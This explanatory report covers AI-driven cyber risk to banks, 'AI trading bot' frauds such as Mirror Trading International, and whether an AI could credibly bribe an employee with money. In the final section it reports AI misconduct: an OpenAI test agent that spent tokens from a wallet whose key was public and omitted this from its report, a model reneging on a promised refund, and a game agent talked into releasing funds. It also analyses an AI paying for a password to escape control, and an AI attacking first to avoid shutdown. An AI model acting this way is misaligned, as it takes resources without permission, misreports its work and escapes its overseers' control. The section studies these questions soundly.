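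The number of publicly reported software flaws more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research covered in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws reported in 2026. Banks would have little trouble keeping up if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would use, but they usually have to guess.

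Attackers can also move quickly once a flaw is public. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of the flaw being published. Five more groups followed within a week. If a bank installs patches once a month, the chance that its scheduled date would fall within those first four days is only about 13%.

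Old systems make the problem worse because their makers may no longer patch them. The bank then has to replace the system, which can take years, or isolate it behind other defences. Shared suppliers are another problem. If a hundred banks use one company's remote-access software, a single flaw exposes all of them on the same day, and none can fix it before the supplier does. Quantitative funds had a similar problem in August 2007, when they found out that they held the same positions only because they all lost money at once.

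### What the authorities demanded

Finance ministers and central bankers discussed Mythos at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Washington in April 2026. The Fund issued a warning in May, and the Financial Stability Board addressed the subject in a letter in August.

European authorities went furthest in asking banks to act by a fixed date. In June, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) judged the risk of a cyberattack disrupting the whole financial system to be "severe", up from "elevated" in March (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). In its formal warning, the ESRB said AI will help defenders too, but attackers will probably gain more in the short to medium term. Attackers can adopt a new tool immediately, whereas a bank has to test it, satisfy regulators and keep its services running.

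On 7 July the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, wrote to their chief executives. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, gave them until 31 October to submit a plan with named responsibilities, money and deadlines. The letter sets these priorities:

| When | What banks should do |
|---|---|
| Soon | Protect systems that face the internet, starting with those at the edge of the bank's network |
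| Soon | Install patches faster and in larger numbers |
| Soon | Improve monitoring, with AI tools where suitable |
| Soon | Check that suppliers can keep up |
| Later | Replace or isolate old systems |
| Later | Limit how far an intruder can move inside the network |
| Later | Practise recovering from a large attack |

Most of this is ordinary good practice, and Buch acknowledges that AI adds speed and scale more than it adds entirely new risks. The letter also tells banks to fix weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 test of how well banks would recover from a cyberattack, so some banks had evidently known about their problems for two years. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on computer risks from September 2026 to February 2027.

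The banks send their plans to their supervisors, not to the public, so outsiders cannot yet judge them. The ECB has said that it will compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. Even a good plan only states what a bank intends to do. The number of days each bank now takes to install an urgent patch would be better evidence of its readiness, but no such figures are public as of early December 2026.

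Besides theft, the authorities worry about payment systems that stop working and customers who lose confidence, and their documents deal mainly with these risks. An attacker could cause such damage without making any money, or could demand a ransom to end it. A program trying to make money would still have to collect the ransom and keep it.

### How alarming is the record so far?

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

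This is more reassuring than the ESRB's warning, and it is based on real attacks instead of tests. It also fits the Google figures, which show that attackers used very few of the thousands of new flaws. But the two authorities disagree less than they seem to, because good security practice includes installing patches promptly, and the ESRB mainly fears that banks will no longer manage to. The British agency could also judge only the attacks it knew about. Many of those came from people using cheap open models or illicitly resold access, so they are weak evidence of what a hostile government could do with a stronger system.

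Models that can attack widely used software have existed since at least April, and no bank is publicly known to have lost a fortune to one. This counts against the worry that such models would quickly lead to huge thefts from banks, but eight months is a short time, and the Bangladesh Bank thieves took longer than that to prepare.

### Attack and defence with the same models

A bank can use an AI model to search its own code for flaws before attackers do. Xiao and colleagues designed SCONE-bench partly so that smart contract developers could run the same agent before any customer's money is at stake. Each check costs $1.22, which most developers could afford.

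Defenders have had some successes. OECD's *AI Uncovers Critical Zcash Vulnerability, Triggers Crypto Market Crash* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 found a four-year-old flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. The price fell by nearly 38% after the news came out. Anyone who knew of the flaw beforehand could have made money by selling Zcash short, even without counterfeiting any coins.

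An AI code review can also make software seem safer than it is, since a single missed flaw can be enough for a large theft. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard wallets, devices that store the keys to people's Bitcoin. The tools missed a flaw in how two parts of the software worked together, and thieves used it to steal more than $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026).

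The models are worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on exploitation but produced a correct fix in only 23.4% of cases. A correct fix has to stop the attack and leave the contract working for honest customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixes stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of them also let normal transactions through, because the model had mostly just disabled the faulty function.

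Many cryptocurrency companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and AI has greatly increased the number of both good and worthless reports. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackenProof, which handles such reports, received about 6,100 a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. AI now sorts 70% of them without human help. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana blockchain, make researchers destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report they want considered for a reward, which discourages spam but also costs honest researchers money.

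Banks have unequal access to the strongest models. JPMorgan Chase was among the first members of Project Glasswing, while eurozone banks had no access to some restricted models in July, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026). The ESRB wants European institutions to get access and warns that a weak bank can endanger stronger ones connected to it. Small banks are at a particular disadvantage because a security team costs much the same for a thousand customers as for a million.

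Wider access would help those banks, but each additional user increases the risk that a model could leak or that a dishonest employee could misuse it. Restricting a model gives its first users only a temporary head start. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, between November 2026 and May 2027. The eurozone banks' plans were due on October 31.

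## What happens to people who accept offers of AI trading profits?

Customers voluntarily send money to swindlers who advertise a trading AI, so the swindlers do not have to break into a bank. The customers see only a website showing the program's results, which the swindlers can make up.

### How the fraud works

Suppose 100 people each send $1,000 to a man who says his program earns 10% a month. He keeps $30,000, leaves $70,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet and trades nothing. His website adds 10% a month to every balance, so after six months each customer sees $1,772. When ten of them ask for everything back, he pays them promptly, and they tell their friends. This is a Ponzi scheme, which pays some investors with money that other investors put in.

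The $70,000 could have paid only 39 of the 100 customers the balances shown on the website. The scheme survives as long as most customers leave their money in or new deposits arrive fast enough. Customers who test it by withdrawing a small sum learn very little, since an honest fund and a new Ponzi scheme would both pay.

Other swindlers pay out little or nothing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how they contact victims by text message, advertisement or dating app and direct them to a fake trading platform that shows rising profits. They may offer loans to encourage a larger investment. When a victim tries to withdraw money, the swindlers demand taxes and fees first, then disappear. A real broker can deduct its fees from the balance, so a demand for new money is a strong sign of fraud. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes, using trafficked people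 as forced labour.

Some victims then pay another swindler who promises to recover their money. The FBI's complaint centre received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International.

### Mirror Trading International

Cornelius Johannes Steynberg founded Mirror Trading International (MTI) in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in April 2019. Members deposited bitcoin, which MTI said it would use to trade currencies. Some real trading took place at first. At least 361 members had accounts in their own names at FXChoice, a broker in Belize. Steynberg later testified that human traders made good profits for two months and then lost about 80% in June.

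Mirror Trading International (MTI) told members it had found a trading system to recover their losses, but could use it only if they pooled their money. From August 2019 it advertised an AI "bot" that it claimed earned 10% a month and had lost money on only one day. Anyone could join with $100 and no trading experience. Members also earned bonuses for recruiting others, including a one-off 10% for a direct referral. MTI's terms said these bonuses came from trading profits, according to De Wet (2023), in *Bester N.O and Others v Mirror Trading International (Pty) Ltd*.

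The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order for Final Judgment by Default* (2023) shows that MTI took in at least 29,421 bitcoin but deposited only 1,847, about 6%, in its trading account. The account lost money overall, and Steynberg made many of the trades by hand on a mobile device. The statements that members saw came from a demo account, which trades pretend money, and MTI had deleted the losing trades.

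Members noticed in June 2020 that these statements did not match the real trades and complained to FXChoice. The broker blocked the account within days and asked for audited accounts, which MTI did not supply. In August FXChoice marked the account as fraudulent and froze the remaining 1,280 bitcoin. MTI had lost its only known trading account, but it kept reporting profits. Steynberg told members that it had moved to another broker, Trade300, which he appears to have invented.

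MTI collapsed in December 2020, when so many members were withdrawing money that it could not pay them. One member asked a court to liquidate the company, and Steynberg disappeared. Police in Brazil detained him a year later, and he had died by April 2024.

In April 2023 the US court ordered Steynberg to pay $1.73 billion to victims and a penalty of the same size, according to *Federal Court Orders South African CEO to Pay Over $3.4 Billion* (2023) from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. The penalty was the largest in any CFTC case. Steynberg never answered the charges, so the judge heard only one side. But a South African court reached much the same conclusion that month in a case that other people from MTI did contest. BehindMLM's *Mirror Trading International ruled a Ponzi scheme in SA* quotes the South African judge's finding that MTI was an unlawful Ponzi scheme and that the AI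 bot apparently "never existed or traded". The ruling voided the agreements of roughly 200,000 members, according to The Citizen's *Court rules that Bitcoin scam MTI is a Ponzi scheme*.

The $1.73 billion overstates what members lost in the ordinary sense. It values every bitcoin at nearly $59,000, the price in March 2021, though a bitcoin cost around $10,000 for much of 2020. At that price the deposits would have been worth about $294 million. Some of the bitcoin also went back to members as false profits. But if members had kept their bitcoin, each one would have been worth nearly $59,000 by March 2021, so the higher figure is a fair measure of what joining cost them.

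### Winners who may have to repay

Some members took out more than they had put in, and MTI's liquidators want the money back. Under South African law, a court can cancel a payment for which an insolvent company received nothing of value. If the payment was made in the two years before liquidation, the recipient has to prove that the company was still solvent afterwards. MTI had existed for less than two years, so all its payments fall within that period.

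The South African judge refused to give the liquidators general permission to recover money from the winners, partly because the winners might not have known that MTI was a fraud. The liquidators have since pursued people individually. *Re Mirror Trading International (Pty) Ltd* (Leech, 2026) describes their claims in England against 54 respondents under South African and British insolvency law. One respondent asked the court to throw out the claims, but the judge refused in May 2026, according to South Square's *New Judgment* (2026). The claims can therefore continue, though they may not succeed. In Singapore, the liquidators have identified 29 people they might sue for a total of about S$22 million, an average of about S$760,000 each, according to *Re Mirror Trading International (Pty) Ltd (in liquidation) and others* (Xu, 2026).

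An early investor in a Ponzi scheme can receive real money, spend it, and face a demand to return it more than five years later.

### Warnings and cases about exaggerated AI

The CFTC used MTI as the case study in its public warning *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines* (2024). The regulator had seen promoters promise returns of tens of thousands of percent and programs that won every trade. It told readers that AI cannot predict the future or sudden market changes. It also advised them to check how old a trading website is, search for copies of the staff's photographs and ask someone they trust for a second opinion.

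The claim about prediction is too strong if taken literally, since a program that forecasts slightly better than chance can be very profitable, as Medallion was. But the regulator was right about the promises. Even a return of 10% a month compounds to 214% a year, more than three times Medallion's average before fees.

The SEC has dealt with a milder problem, genuine firms that exaggerate their use of AI. Its March 2024 cases against Delphia and Global Predictions were the first such cases, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* (2024). From 2019 to 2023, Delphia, based in Toronto, said it used machine learning on its clients' data to help choose investments. The data included their spending and social media activity, according to Accounting Today's *SEC charges advisors over misleading AI claims*. The SEC found that Delphia could not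 do this. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

The SEC (2024) charged the firms with misleading clients about their methods, not with stealing deposits. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. In October 2024 the SEC brought a similar case against Rimar Capital, which had raised nearly $4 million with false claims about automated AI trading.

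A December 2025 case was much closer to MTI. The SEC accused three supposed cryptocurrency platforms and four investment clubs of taking at least $14 million from the public. According to its complaint, the clubs attracted people through social media, gave them share tips that supposedly came from AI, then sent them to the platforms, where no trading took place. People who tried to withdraw had to pay fees first.

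### Deepfake advertisements and the 2025 losses

AI can also help swindlers find and persuade victims, whatever investment they are selling. In July 2023 a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance journalist, appeared in a Facebook advertisement for an investment scheme falsely linked to Elon Musk. The FBI has seen investment clubs use artificial videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Swindlers use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently.

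The newest full-year figures from the FBI's complaint centre cover 2025, the first year in which it counted complaints that mention AI:

| Investment fraud reported in 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| With a reported link to AI | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |

Complaints linked to AI made up 6% of the total and 7% of the losses. The higher average loss could mean that AI makes swindlers more persuasive, or that people who lose more describe the fraud in more detail. People aged 60 and over lost $3.5 billion to investment fraud of all kinds. Fraud involving cryptocurrency investments accounted for $7.2 billion, so cryptocurrency features in these complaints much more often than AI does.

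The FBI believes that many victims do not realise a swindler used AI, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the centre's total for AI-related crime a minimum. That is probably right for AI-related crime as a whole, but not necessarily for trading bots. The $632 million includes losses by people who saw a deepfake advertising something ordinary, as well as by people who believed in a trading AI that did not exist. No official figure separates the two groups, so nobody knows how much people lose to false trading bots.

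### A 5,860% return in two days

One of the best-known claims of 2026 involved Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The Los Angeles Times reported that a post claiming an AI agent had made 5,860% in two days got 4.7 million views. Wijaya's *Is the "$50 $2,980 Polymarket AI Bot" Real?* quotes what is probably the same post, in which someone gives an AI $50, tells it to pay for itself "or you die", and finds $2,980 in the account 48 hours later, a gain of 5,860%.

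Another account, itself run by an AI agent, replied that the claim was impossible. Both accounts are anonymous, so the reply does not settle much, but the claimed gain is also hard to believe. At the same rate, the $50 would have become $10.6 million after six days and about $38 billion after ten. A single lucky bet at long odds could turn $50 into $2,980, but that would not help anyone predict the result of the next bet. Polymarket's trades are public, so someone with a genuine record can name the account and let others check it.

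Similar posts have led readers to malware. People looking for a free trading bot are convenient targets because they expect to install an unfamiliar program and connect it to an account with money in it.

Video is no better as evidence. The Wall Street Journal's *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket* (2026) reports that Polymarket paid dozens of mostly college-aged people to film themselves placing bets on copies of its website. They were told to hide the payments, and some of them filmed false wins. More than 50 real accounts had placed one of the bets shown in the videos, and all of them lost. The fake bets totaled about $1.9 million, according to Tech Brew's *Polymarket’s $1.9 million fiction*. The videos showed people betting, but the same method would work for a bot.

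### What 1% a day would mean

Swindlers often promise something that sounds more modest, such as 1% per trading day. A year has about 252 trading days, so $1,000 grows as follows if the customer leaves the profits in the account:

| Time | Calculation | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,000 × 1.01²⁵² | about $12,300 |
| 5 years | $1,000 × 1.01¹²⁶⁰ | about $279 million |
| 10 years | $1,000 × 1.01²⁵²⁰ | about $78 trillion |

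The last figure, grown from one customer's $1,000, is more than the value of the whole US stock market. MTI could not have kept its promise indefinitely either. At 10% a month, 29,421 bitcoin would grow in less than six years to more than the 21 million that can ever exist.

A trader can make 1% in a day, and rarely having a losing day doesn't prove fraud, since Virtu managed it. But Virtu earned a limited number of dollars each day, while MTI offered the same percentage return on any amount people sent.

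### Why sell a program that works?

A strategy can profitably use only a limited amount of money, which is another reason to distrust anyone selling one. Jay Malavia, whose company makes software for betting on prediction markets, told the Los Angeles Times that if he had a working trading bot, "I wouldn't give it to you". Suppose a program earns 30% a year on up to $10 million, and nothing beyond that. An owner with $10 million gains nothing by accepting strangers' money, because it would only displace his own.

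An owner with $1 million, by contrast, has a good reason to look for clients, as David Shaw did when he started his firm. Alone, the owner makes $300,000 a year. If he also manages $9 million for clients and charges 2% of their money and 20% of their profits, he earns another $720,000. Sharing risk is another honest reason. The program might stop working, and an owner may prefer collecting fees on other people's money to keeping all his own savings in the program.

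These reasons become weaker as the promised return rises. At 30% a year, the owner needs almost nine years to turn $1 million into $10 million without outside money. At 1% per trading day, he needs 11 months, and after that he would be giving investors profits he could keep. He would also have little reason to collect $100 at a time from beginners when a few rich investors could supply the whole sum.

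Selling a program that works for a monthly fee makes even less sense, because ten thousand customers running it would send the same orders and move prices against one another. If the program does not work, the seller still collects $500,000 a month from 10,000 customers paying $50 each, until they cancel.

The selection argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt offers of huge returns to small investors, but a weak reason to doubt a fund that charges ordinary fees for ordinary returns. For such a fund, it matters more who holds the money and who checks the accounts. Steynberg kept members' bitcoin in his own wallets and had no audited accounts. Even these checks can fail, as they did with Bernard Madoff, who reported fairly modest returns to wealthy clients for decades with the help of a dishonest accountant.

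Brokers and exchanges that offer AI agents have a simpler motive, since they charge for trades and agents trade often. They can profit even when the agents lose money, so offering an agent is not evidence that it will make money.

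## Could an AI keep a promise to make someone rich?

Swindlers who advertise a trading AI seldom have one. The older worry is that a real AI would make the offer itself, for example by promising $10 million to an employee of the company that runs it in return for a password. People have role-played versions of this bargain since the early 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI asking a human gatekeeper to release it.

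For the offer to work, the AI must get the money, hold it, pay it and be believed. Getting $10 million is plausible, because the sum is tiny compared with what the best trading firms earn or what thieves took from Bybit. The other three conditions depend more on law and trust than on how clever the AI is.

### Who owns what an AI earns?

The law treats an AI system as property, so it cannot own anything. What it earns normally belongs to the person or company that runs it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, so anyone who owes it money can refuse to pay. They add that its owner may take whatever it does receive and may forbid it to make any bargains.

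An AI also needs a person to open a bank account for it, and that person can empty the account. US banks must collect the name, date of birth, address and identification number of anyone who opens an account, and for a company they must generally identify the people who own or control it, so that the authorities can find a person behind the money. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an agent that won seven small contracts on a job board and earned $14.99, which went to an account its owner could spend from. The agent later lost $12.60 of that in disputes.

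A program can hold money in a blockchain wallet without a bank, but having the wallet's key gives it control of the money, not legal ownership. The program may not have sole control either, because whoever administers the computer that stores the key can usually copy it. In *setting your pet rock free*, the AI developer Nous Research describes an agent called TEE_HEE that was built to prevent this. The agent's key is kept in secure hardware, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the operator cannot read it, and outsiders can check that only the agent has access. The operator can still switch the computer off, which may leave the money inaccessible to everyone.

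An AI that holds money must also resist people who ask for it. In 2024 the makers of a game gave an agent called Freysa about $50,000 in cryptocurrency, told it never to transfer the money, and charged players a fee to try to persuade it to release the funds. One player succeeded after 482 attempts and received about $47,000, according to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*. Stronger models are presumably harder to fool.

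### Truth Terminal and other agents with funds

The best-known AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand performance artist Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in 2024. It wrote to the investor Marc Andreessen that it needed money for hardware, technical help and a "stipend" for Ayrey, and Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous account created a memecoin, GOAT, based on a joke the bot often repeated. Truth Terminal posted in support of the coin, and speculators sent it large amounts of GOAT and other tokens in the hope of more promotion. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) gives two figures for the peak value of its holdings, about $50 million and more than $66 million. Either sum would have been hard to turn into cash, because selling so many tokens would have pushed down their price.

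Ayrey had more control than the phrase "AI millionaire" suggests. The bot could not post without him, and he chose among its possible replies. The Information reports that it promoted GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. He told Walker that he had asked it several times whether it endorsed the coin, found that it always did, and approved the post. Both accounts can be true, because he asked the question without dictating the answer. He also said, in a post quoted by IQ.wiki, that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or something similar. In 2025 he set up an organisation meant to hold the wallets until the law allows AIs to own property.

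Other projects have claimed more independence. ai16z, later renamed ElizaOS, launched in October 2024, and its token was worth more than $2.6 billion at its peak in January 2025. A lawsuit filed in April 2026 alleged that the project had falsely presented itself as a venture fund run by an independent AI, while its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders actually controlled it. Walters called the demand ridiculous but settled, saying he could not afford to fight it, so the outcome does not establish whether the allegations were true. The settlement took all the money that was left, and Walters declared the token dead, according to Cryptoast's *ElizaOS : Le fondateur déclare le token « mort » après un procès* (2026).

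The AI agents with the most everyday authority over money are probably those of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses. It told Fortune (2026) that its agents run shops and cafés, manage suppliers and hire staff without a human decision-maker. The company is describing its own product, but even if the description is accurate, the agents are spending the company's money. A barista hired by one of them does not have to trust an AI to pay her wages, because she can sue her employer.

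OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent found funds by itself. The agent needed tokens to put some programs on a test blockchain, where tokens are worthless, but nobody had given it a wallet containing any. It checked 362 addresses, found one whose key was public, and spent the balance. Its final report left this out, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. The agent had wondered whether taking the tokens was ethical and decided that they were effectively abandoned. It used them for its assigned task, so the case is evidence that an agent may take money without permission, but not that it would keep any for itself.

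### Would the recipient be able to keep the money?

If the AI stole the $10 million, the victim can try to recover it from the employee, and exchanges and token issuers can freeze it before it reaches him. If the money came from market manipulation, a US court can order him to give it up even if nobody accuses him of wrongdoing, unless he has a legitimate claim to it. Profits from honest trading probably belong to the company that runs the AI, which could demand them back.

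The law often protects people who receive money in good faith and give something of value for it. A shopkeeper who unknowingly accepts stolen money for a bicycle can usually keep the money. The employee gave something too, but he would struggle to show good faith after secretly selling a password to his employer's AI.

He may also have committed a crime before any money arrives. Giving an outsider access to a company's computers can break laws on hacking, trade secrets or bribery, and moving money he knows is stolen is money laundering. When his bank asks where $10 million came from, it will probably report him to the authorities if he tells the truth, and lying may be another offence.

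Small, legal favours carry little of this risk. Someone who delivers a parcel for an AI can keep an ordinary fee if the money was legally obtained. The recipient's risk grows with the harm the favour could do, so an AI would find it hardest to pay safely for the favours that most worry safety researchers.

In Karnofsky's version of the offer, the AI gives the employee trading instructions instead of cash, which avoids the transfer. But if the tip came from stolen information, the employee is the one who made the illegal trade.

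### The commitment problem

Once the employee has handed over the password, the AI has what it wanted and gains nothing more by paying. He can see this in advance, so he should doubt the promise even if the AI has the money. Economists call this a commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with a simple game between a buyer and a seller, in which the numbers measure how much each values the outcome. With the AI as the buyer and the employee as the seller, it looks like this:

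| | Employee does the favour | Employee does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI pays | AI 3, employee 3 | AI 0, employee 5 |
| AI does not pay | AI 5, employee 0 | AI 1, employee 1 |

The AI does better by not paying and the employee does better by withholding the password, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although both would get 3 if they honored the deal. Between people, a contract solves this because the cheated party can sue. In Salib and Goldstein's version with courts, cheating brings 2 instead of 5, so both sides keep their word. An employee who sells his company's password can't rely on a court, which would not enforce that bargain even between two humans.

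The promise is even less credible if the AI is gaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) borrows a point from the theory of war, that a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. If the password lets the AI escape its owner's control, the employee who hands it over gives up whatever hold they had over the AI.

An AI with $10 billion might still pay the promised $10 million, because that is only a thousandth of its wealth and a slight preference for honesty might be enough. Developers also train their models to be honest. But the employee cannot check whether the AI intends to pay. A language model's intentions, if it has any, are encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can read reliably, and a system willing to plot against its owner has already given the employee a reason to doubt its honesty. He may not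 even know that he is dealing with an AI, because a swindler could send the same message.

Simulated businesses provide some evidence about how models treat small promises. In Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it, reasoning that "every dollar matters", Inc. reports. It ended the year with $8,017, more than its rivals, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). The models were playing a game about making money, so they may behave better with real customers, but an AI trying to buy its freedom would also have a strong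 reason to save money.

### Payment in advance, escrow and reputation

Payment in advance removes the employee's doubt about whether the AI will pay, but he could then take the $10 million and withhold the password, and the AI cannot sue him. Splitting the deal into ten steps of $1 million would limit what either side could lose, but a password cannot be handed over in parts. Salib and Goldstein note that simultaneous exchange sometimes avoids the problem, though it severely limits which bargains are possible. An AI that needs the favour to make its fortune also cannot pay in advance.

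In escrow, a third party holds the money until the job is done. A smart contract can do this. The AI locks $10 million in it, neither side can withdraw the money alone, and the contract pays out when a stated condition is met. This works well if the blockchain records the condition, such as the transfer of a token, but badly for a favour in the outside world, because somebody has to report whether the favour happened. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands, releases the payment when the worker sends photographic proof, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. A photograph may be enough for a delivery, but it would not show that a password works, and anyone who checked the password would be a witness to the crime.

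The escrow must also hold the whole sum from the start, which rules out promises based on future profits. It doesn't ensure clean title either, since a smart contract can hold stolen money. A program that can bind itself to pay can also bind itself to carry out a threat, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments also helps with extortion.

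Reputation works when people can see how someone has treated others and expect to deal with them again. A company that makes thousands of AI-run purchases a day has good reason to pay for all of them, but a secret bribe is usually a single deal that neither side can talk about. The AI could also escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, and satisfied accomplices couldn't recommend it in public without alerting the police.

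### What a 1% chance of $10 million is worth

Suppose the employee thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI really has the money. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it can get the money to him, then a 20% chance that it chooses to, and finally a 50% chance that he can keep it. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. He has $500,000 in savings and is certain to lose $400,000 of it in missed salary and legal costs if he accepts:

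| Promise | Chance of keeping it | Expected payment | Sure loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $100,000 | $400,000 | −$300,000 |
| $100 million | 1% | $1 million | $400,000 | +$600,000 |
| $100 million | 0.1% | $100,000 | $400,000 | −$300,000 |

The employee has no reason to keep his estimate at 1% when the promised sum rises tenfold, because the AI can promise a large sum as easily as a small one. A larger sum is also harder to obtain, harder to move without a bank noticing and more tempting to keep. The second row therefore doesn't show that a big enough promise always works.

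The average also doesn't reflect how little the extra millions help someone who will probably never see them. The logarithm of wealth, which the Kelly rule uses to size bets, accounts for this. By that measure, a person left with $100,000 and a 1% chance of another $100 million is only as well off as someone with about $107,000. The chance would have to be about 23% for accepting to be as good as keeping the original $500,000. This calculation leaves out prison and any harm the AI might do with the password. But the penalty is not always certain, and someone deep in debt may feel he has little to lose.

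### Have AI systems made such offers?

There is no publicly known, confirmed case of an AI system offering someone wealth in return for a favour without a person setting it up to do so. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an AI could make such an offer in a private conversation, and anyone who accepted would have reason to keep quiet.

AI agents do offer people ordinary wages. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers advertised himself for $5 an hour on RentAHuman, a website built for AI agents to hire people. No agent approached him, and he earned nothing in two days. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, as advertising paid for by an AI start-up. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

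### Should AI systems be able to own property and make contracts?

To protect humans, Salib and Goldstein want to make some of an AI's promises enforceable. They propose giving AIs as capable as people the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. Today, they argue, a capable AI with goals of its own expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it, so it has reason to attack first, and humans who realise this have reason to do the same. In their model, a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 points and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, they get 1,000 each, and if neither does, they get 3,000 each.

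An agreement not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But a court could deal with a breach of a small trade, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Each honest trade is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

This result holds only if the relationship lasts. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the two sides would expect only 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 points, and attacking first would look better. Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution needs trade with no fixed end, and that both sides could still attack if each expects the other to.

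The proposal would not make the $10 million bribe enforceable, since courts refuse to enforce contracts to commit crimes, but it could make the bribe less necessary. An AI that could legally rent a computer with its own earnings would have less reason to ask an employee for one in secret, and it would have property to lose if it broke the law.

One objection is that an AI with property could use it to buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties along with rights, such as disclosing how they use their computers and not improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AIs broad rights to privacy and to copy themselves. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights can at worst delay the conflict. But a delay could be dangerous if the AI used the time to become too strong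 to defeat.

Mohseni objects that trade protects humans only while they have some leverage. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of the world's resources to live as well as before. An AI that cares nothing for them will leave them that tenth only if it produces more with the other nine tenths and human help than with everything and no help. If it could produce 95% as much from the same resources without human help, it would do better by taking everything, unless people could impose large enough losses on it for refusing the deal.

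Salib and Goldstein reply that people can remain useful for a long time, even to an AI that is better at every task, because an AI with limited computing power would gain by leaving the less valuable work to humans. They concede that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it needed nothing from people and risked nothing by attacking them. Their proposal is therefore meant for the period before such systems exist, and nobody knows how long that will be.
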